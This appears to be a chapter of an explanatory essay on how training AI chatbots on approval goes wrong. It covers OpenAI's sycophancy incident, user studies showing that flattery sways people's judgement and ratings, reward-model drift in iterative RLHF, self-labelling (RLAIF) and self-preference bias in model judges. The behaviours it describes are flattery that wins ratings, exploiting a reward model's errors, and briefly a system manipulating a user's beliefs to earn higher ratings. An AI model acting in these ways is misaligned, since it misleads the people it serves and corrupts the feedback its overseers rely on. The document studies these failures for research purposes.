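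OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the several signals the company already used, which cover matters such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update also included changes intended to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

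Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results over their impressions.

The A/B test was a weak check on this update. OpenAI uses such tests to measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly to earn better ratings from those clicks. If users tend to rate flattering answers higher, both the training and the test will favour flattery.

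OpenAI's diagnosis is plausible, but the company calls it an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also wrote that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users.

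If the diagnosis is right, the main problem was that OpenAI optimised a poor proxy. Its written specification already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk. More information about what users valued might have helped, but OpenAI knew enough to see that approval wasn't all it was aiming for.

### Whether real users prefer flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that flattery can affect both people's judgement and their ratings. They first found that 11 language models endorsed the actions of the person asking 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments on conflicts between people, with 2,405 participants in total. Each participant received either sycophantic replies, which took their side, or replies that didn't.

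In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read one reply. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed participants' answers on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
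|---|---|---|---|
| Read a reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Read a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Discussed their own conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the style of the reply nor its supposed source significantly affected these results. Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more willing to use the same model again. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher, both in the first reading experiment and in the live conversations.

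A learner that treated these ratings as a measure of good advice would have the wrong response model, at least if we accept the forum's verdicts. This conclusion is less certain for the live conversations, because nobody had established who was right in those conflicts. Someone who felt more justified after the conversation may have been blaming themselves too much before it. The experiments compared two kinds of AI reply, so they don't show whether people would have judged better without AI advice.

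*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included that comparison and got a more reassuring result. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the study then randomly assigned them to decide alone, with an ordinary chatbot, or with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

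The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, probably because it also gave them useful information. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect, but it didn't push people significantly further apart than they would have been without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent had expected AI advice to push people apart.

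Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. They were somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker. These results may differ from Cheng and colleagues' because the two studies compared different amounts of flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot about as sycophantic as commercial models with a less sycophantic one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical chatbot with a much more sycophantic one. Both results make sense if people like moderate flattery but dislike a lot of it. The kinds of decision also differed, and people may want more support after an argument with a friend than when choosing an investment.

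Preferences also differ between people and depend on what we ask them. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Most of them (54.6 per cent) chose the sycophantic chatbot. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A system trained on which chatbot people return to would therefore learn something different from one trained on which advice they find useful.

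### When answers distort the next reward model

Training can also go wrong when people's preferences never change and their feedback is accurate. As the chatbot changes during RLHF, many developers collect feedback on its new answers and refit the reward model to that feedback. The chatbot therefore affects which mistakes the next reward model will make. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies such a loop with the user's taste fixed, whereas Wei and colleagues let it drift.

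Suppose the true value to users of an answer with agreeableness *y* is 2*y* − *y*², which reaches its maximum of 1 at *y* = 1. The reward model can represent only a straight line, *r*(*y*) = *w* · *y*, and the developers refit it to the latest answers after each change to the chatbot. They train the chatbot in small steps to maximise the reward model's score minus 0.125*y*², a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot.

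If the chatbot's answers have an agreeableness of 1, the refitted line has a slope of 1, so the reward model predicts that more agreeable answers are better. The chatbot becomes more agreeable until it settles at 1.6, where its answers are worth 0.64. The reward model scores these answers correctly because it has just learned from feedback on them. But it gives the best answer a score of 0.4 instead of 1, and the chatbot no longer produces answers that would reveal the mistake.

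Gauthier and colleagues describe the process as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and takes account of how the other will respond. The chatbot's policy moves first, and the reward model responds by fitting the feedback on its answers. If *θ* stands for the policy's parameters, *φ*\*(*θ*) for the reward model's parameters after refitting and *J* for the policy's score minus the penalty, the full effect of a small change in the policy is

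*dJ*/*dθ* = ∂*J*/∂*θ* + (∂*J*/∂*φ*) · (*dφ*\*/*dθ*).

Standard training uses only the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second term, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, measures how a change in the policy will affect its score by changing the reward model. In the example, including this term moves the chatbot from 1.6 to about 0.89, where its answers are worth 0.99.

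The full correction is too expensive to compute for large models. Gauthier and colleagues' practical version, foresighted policy optimization, adds to each answer's score a multiple of

−(*r* − *U*) · ‖∇*r*‖²,

where *r* is the predicted reward, *U* is the true value and the last factor measures how easily training can change the prediction. This lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones. When the chatbot in the example has settled at 1.6, the reward model gives 0.68 to an answer with agreeableness 1.7, which is worth 0.51, and 0.60 to one with agreeableness 1.5, which is worth 0.75. The correction therefore pushes the chatbot back towards less agreeable answers.

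Developers don't know *U*, so Gauthier and colleagues also tried estimating the error from the reward model's last update. If refitting has just lowered the model's score for an answer, they assume the score is still too high.

### Tests of the correction

In a small simulation with a known true value, standard training approached the best behaviour and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. The corrected version used the true values, which a real developer wouldn't have. Standard training also did much better with a larger reward model, or when it learned from all past data instead of only recent answers. The feedback therefore contained enough information to identify the true value, but the chatbot was optimising a poor proxy because the reward model was too simple or was trained on too little of the data.

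Gauthier and colleagues also trained a small language model, using a frozen copy of the original model in place of human evaluators. They compared the results on 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and another language model judged the answers.

| Compared with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction that uses the simulated evaluator's true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
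| Correction that estimates the error | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The version that developers could use therefore had only a modest advantage. The test is also indirect, because the simulated evaluator preferred answers whose wording it rated as probable, while the judge assessed truthfulness. A win on truthfulness therefore doesn't show that the correction recovered the simulated evaluator's preferences.

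In this analysis, a chatbot that anticipates its effect on the reward model can't gain much by trying to make high scores easier to get, because people's feedback is accurate and their preferences are fixed. To score well after refitting, it has to give answers that people really value. If the chatbot could instead talk people into giving higher ratings, foresight would give it a reason to do so, as it gave the system in the previous section a reason to convert Bob to conspiracy theories. The benefit of the correction therefore depends on the quality of the feedback.

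### Whether better feedback could recover the target

Developers could respond to these failures by asking for ratings later, using outside evaluators or randomly varying which chatbot people talk to. Each method can provide information that immediate clicks don't.

Delayed ratings would help most where users discover the result without having to investigate. A traveller who arrives at the airport and finds they have no ticket will no longer give the booking system a thumbs-up. Williams and colleagues list short-sightedness among the reasons that users may reward harmful answers, and OpenAI also blamed short-term feedback in its first diagnosis. But someone who follows bad advice not to apologise to a friend may not find out how the friend would have responded. And if the advice has changed what they want, a later rating will reflect their new preferences.

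Delayed ratings can also miss the users whose feedback is most needed. Suppose that advice turns out badly for 30 users in 100, and that 20 of those 30 stop using the chatbot before anyone asks them about it. If the other 80 all answer honestly, 87.5 per cent will report a good result, although only 70 per cent of the original 100 had one. To correct the estimate, developers would have to follow up with the users who left.

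Outside evaluators aren't the ones being flattered, and people can recognise flattery when asked about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than others, a large difference. Asking people whether a chatbot is flattering may therefore reveal sycophancy that asking whether they like it would miss. Outside evaluators still need to see what the system did, and the AI filter in Williams and colleagues' booking task missed the subtler manipulation. Someone also has to decide when an outsider's judgement should override the user's. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about its update, but the company gave more weight to the users who liked it.

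Randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot can show how it affects them, because the groups should otherwise be similar on average, but it can't show which effects are good. If the experimenters measure only clicks, a more flattering chatbot may look like an improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann avoided this problem for decisions with correct answers, where the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. In decisions that depend on people's own preferences, the chatbot made people more confident that they had chosen well, but Cheng and colleagues found that flattery can also make people more certain they are right. For a choice such as how much money to give away, the experiment could measure how much the chatbot changed people's decisions, but not whether it improved them.

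## Labels produced by the learner itself

Developers can have a language model label answers instead of people, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Liu and colleagues describe RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer to another with the probability that a language model does. If the labelling model is the learner itself or a copy of it, training can continue indefinitely without any more human judgments.

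### Where human input remains

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to be harmless without asking people which answers were harmful. They started with a chatbot that had learned to be helpful from human comparisons. It answered prompts meant to draw out harmful advice, criticised its answers according to written principles and rewrote them. A second model learned from the rewritten answers and produced pairs of new ones. For each pair, a labelling model picked the less harmful answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and these choices helped train a reward model in the usual way.

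No person made any of the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, but people contributed a lot in other ways. The researchers wrote 16 principles for each stage and sample judgements for the labelling model to follow. People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts and made 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness. The principles also rely on what the models had learned from a huge amount of human writing. Under one principle, the labelling model picks the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The principle doesn't define wisdom or ethics, so the model has to use what it learned from how people write about them.

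*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI labels with human labels and estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. People preferred summaries from a model trained on AI labels to those from the original model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a model trained on human labels. The labelling model was usually much larger than the model being trained, but in one test on helpful dialogue they were the same model, and people still preferred the trained version to the original 66 per cent of the time.

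In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of training for three rounds, with the model judging its own answers. Human input came mainly through the data used to train the starting model and the instructions for judging.

### Why the labels add no evidence

Write *D* for the human data and the learner before labelling starts, *L* for the labels that the learner then generates, and *R* for the person's reward function. Bayes' rule gives

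*P*(*R* | *D*, *L*) = *P*(*R* | *D*) · *P*(*L* | *D*, *R*) / *P*(*L* | *D*).

The learner generates *L* from *D* and some random numbers. Once *D* is fixed, the person's values don't affect the labels, so *P*(*L* | *D*, *R*) = *P*(*L* | *D*). The two terms cancel, so the probability of each reward function stays the same and the labels add no evidence. A learner's choice of questions cancels for the same reason, but the person's answers to those questions are still evidence.

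The argument requires *D* to include everything about the person that affects the labels. When Lee and colleagues used a larger model to produce labels for a smaller one, the labels could pass on information that only the larger model had learned from human writing. That information was new to the smaller model, but not to anyone who already had both models and their training data.

The labelling model also can't use anything outside *D*. Suppose a booking system predicts that a person will accept only direct journeys under four hours. If it checks the timetable before labelling journeys, its labels will contain new facts about trains, and it will make better bookings. But the timetable doesn't show whether that prediction is correct, because the trains would run at the same times whatever the person wanted. An outside fact is evidence about *R* only if its probability depends on *R*, as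 with a record of the person's past bookings.

New human judgements do provide such evidence, and a few of them can make many AI labels more useful. Liu and colleagues mention work that combines the two. Suppose a model approves 70 per cent of 10,000 answers. A person checks a random 200 of them and approves 62 per cent, while the model approved 72 per cent of the same 200. The model seems to approve about 10 percentage points too many, so the estimate for the whole set is 60 per cent. This is lower than the person's 62 per cent because, judging by the model's labels, the sample was slightly better than average.

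### How a learner can become certain by itself

A learner that treats its own labels as human answers can become certain without learning anything. Suppose a booking system has two equally likely hypotheses about a person. Under the first, the person says "yes" to 80 per cent of night trains, and under the second, to 20 per cent. Instead of asking, the system draws an answer from its own predictions. The chance of a "yes" is

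0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

If the learner draws "yes" and counts this as the person's answer, its beliefs move from 50:50 to 80:20. They should have stayed at 50:50, because the person hasn't said anything. The mistake also makes the learner more likely to draw "yes" again.

| Labels so far | Belief in the first hypothesis | Chance that the next label is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
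| Yes | 80% | 68% |
| Yes, yes | 94% | 76% |
| Yes, yes, yes | 98% | 79% |

Each "no" cancels one "yes", but the system still becomes certain in the end. Its labels have the same probabilities as if a coin toss had chosen a hypothesis at the start and every label had then been drawn from that hypothesis. With enough labels, the system identifies the chosen hypothesis. The coin toss has nothing to do with the person, so the system is wrong half the time. After ten labels, the most likely result is eight of one kind and two of the other, which already gives odds of 4,096 to 1.

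Suppose the system had started with good evidence for odds of 90:10. It would settle on the likelier hypothesis 90 per cent of the time, whether or not that hypothesis was true, so it would end up wrong 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the time. If it had chosen the likelier hypothesis without using the labels, it would have been wrong only 10 per cent of the time. Self-labelling also removes the system's uncertainty, so it no longer has any reason to ask the person.

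Bai and colleagues also had trouble with overconfident labels. When their labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the chatbot learned to write more extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent worked better.

### Computation without new evidence

Training a model on its own labels can improve its answers even if those labels contain no new evidence. The information argument applies to an ideal reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion its data support. A real learner has not, so it can use computation to get more out of the evidence it has. In the same way, someone who multiplies 17 by 23 learns that the answer is 391, although it already followed from what they knew.

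Sometimes a model can recognise that an answer is bad but would still write it. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a chatbot trained to be helpful explained how to get into a neighbour's wifi. When asked to criticise its answer, it pointed out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. Training the chatbot on corrected answers teaches it to use that knowledge when it first responds. A labelling model can also apply a written principle to far more answers than the people who wrote it could read.

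Self-labelling can reduce random error too. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study a model whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability *π* that it gives that answer. With unlimited data, each round of training makes the new probability proportional to

*π*^(1 + *β*),

where *β* controls the size of the change. If *β* is 1, a model that gives one of two answers 60 per cent of the time will give it 69, 84 and then 96 per cent of the time over three rounds.

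Suppose the answer the model favours is correct for 80 per cent of questions. At first, the model gives that answer 60 per cent of the time, so it is right 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56 per cent of the time. After many rounds, it almost always gives its favoured answer, so it is right nearly 80 per cent of the time. Its accuracy improves greatly without any new evidence, but for the other 20 per cent of questions it now assigns almost all its probability to the wrong answer.

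Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But they count a model as failing when it gives its most likely answer a probability of one half or less. Their guarantee is therefore about the model's consistency, and people might still prefer a different answer.

The gains can also spread between questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines training that rewards whichever answer a model gives most often. On problems left out of training, wrong majority answers became correct about three times as often as they would have if new samples had simply been drawn. The paper concludes that such labels can replace checked answers when a model's errors are rare and specific to individual questions, but should fail when the same misconception affects many questions. Errors about what people value may often affect many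 questions. A model that overrates confident answers is likely to do so on many subjects, and a majority vote among its own judgements would repeat the error.

### Agreement with people and preference for one's own answers

Models now agree with people fairly often about the quality of answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to sort 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and compared the groups with scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experts and the models agreed 79.8 per cent of the time on whether two answers were equally good, although the researchers had chosen the answers for their similar scores. In an older test they cite, people agreed with each other 81 to 82 per cent of the time and with GPT-4 80 to 85 per cent.

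AI and human labels aren't interchangeable, even when their rates of agreement are similar. If different people misjudge different answers, many of their errors cancel out in a large dataset. One model's errors are more likely to follow a pattern, which a chatbot can learn to exploit.

A model's preference for its own answers would be especially harmful in self-training. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed it. All eight favoured their own answers, by 0.32 positions (Qwen 3.8 27B) to 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). Naming the models made little difference, reducing the average from 1.24 to 1.15 on a subset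 of 200 questions. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the results show that the models disagree but not which is right.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no preference of this kind when they hid authorship on a task without correct answers. But models scored a selection higher when told it was their own and lower when told it was another model's, regardless of which model had made it.

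Clear criteria don't solve the problem either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say that a failing program would pass when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had, although 97 per cent of its verdicts were correct overall. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. In a test of instruction-following, a majority vote among five models from different families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

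Much of what looks like self-preference may come from difficult questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, so they compared how often models favoured their own wrong answers with how often they favoured other models' wrong answers to the same questions. When they repeated four earlier studies, mostly with older models than those Ansari and colleagues used, uncertainty about the answers accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the reported effects were no longer statistically significant.

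This is reassuring about using a model to judge other models, but less so about self-training. Even without any preference for its own work, a model may approve its wrong answers because it can't tell that they are wrong. Asking the model to judge qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately reduced self-preference by 31.5 per cent on average in tests by Yang and colleagues.

### Repeated training, with and without people

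Self-training can keep raising benchmark scores for a while. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that earlier methods soon stopped improving because they didn't make the model a better judge. When the model also judged its own judgements, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent. But another language model picks the winners on this benchmark, so the gain is only indirect evidence that people would prefer the answers.

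Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out what happens over many rounds if the human data always come from the same source. Suppose that a fraction *λ* of each round's training data comes from the latest model and the rest is new human data. With unlimited data, the difference between the model's output and the human data after *t* rounds is

*λ*ᵗ × (the difference at the start).

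If 10 per cent of the data is human, only 12 per cent of the original difference remains after 20 rounds. If none is human, the model never changes. Unlike the booking system, this learner fits only its latest data each round instead of adding them to earlier evidence, so it doesn't become falsely certain. With limited samples, it could still drift or lose rare kinds of output.

Keeping all the old data slows the correction. Suppose the original dataset is as large as each later addition, and 10 per cent of each addition is human data. After 20 rounds, 77 per cent of the original difference between the model and the human data remains. The difference eventually disappears, but the model then only matches the human data, including any mistakes people made in it.

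People can also provide information without writing anything, by choosing among a model's outputs. Suppose a model writes answers A and B equally often, and a person with fixed tastes picks A from 73 per cent of the pairs that contain both. If developers retrain the model on the chosen answers three times, A's share rises from 50 per cent to 62, 72 and then 82 per cent. If the person preferred B just as strongly, A's share would fall to 38, 28 and then 18 per cent. The model wrote every answer in both cases, but the person's choices determined which one became more common.

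Wei and colleagues show that when a person picks from a very large number of outputs, retraining multiplies each output's share by a factor proportional to exp(*τ* · value), where value is the value the person assigns to that output. The self-rewarding model studied by Fu and colleagues follows the same rule, but with the logarithm of the model's own probability for the output as the value.

Wei and colleagues also cite work showing that repeated selection steers a model towards what people want if their preferences stay fixed, and that malicious users can steer it elsewhere. But if the model's outputs change people's tastes, their choices will partly reflect its influence, as in the example of cheerful and sad songs.
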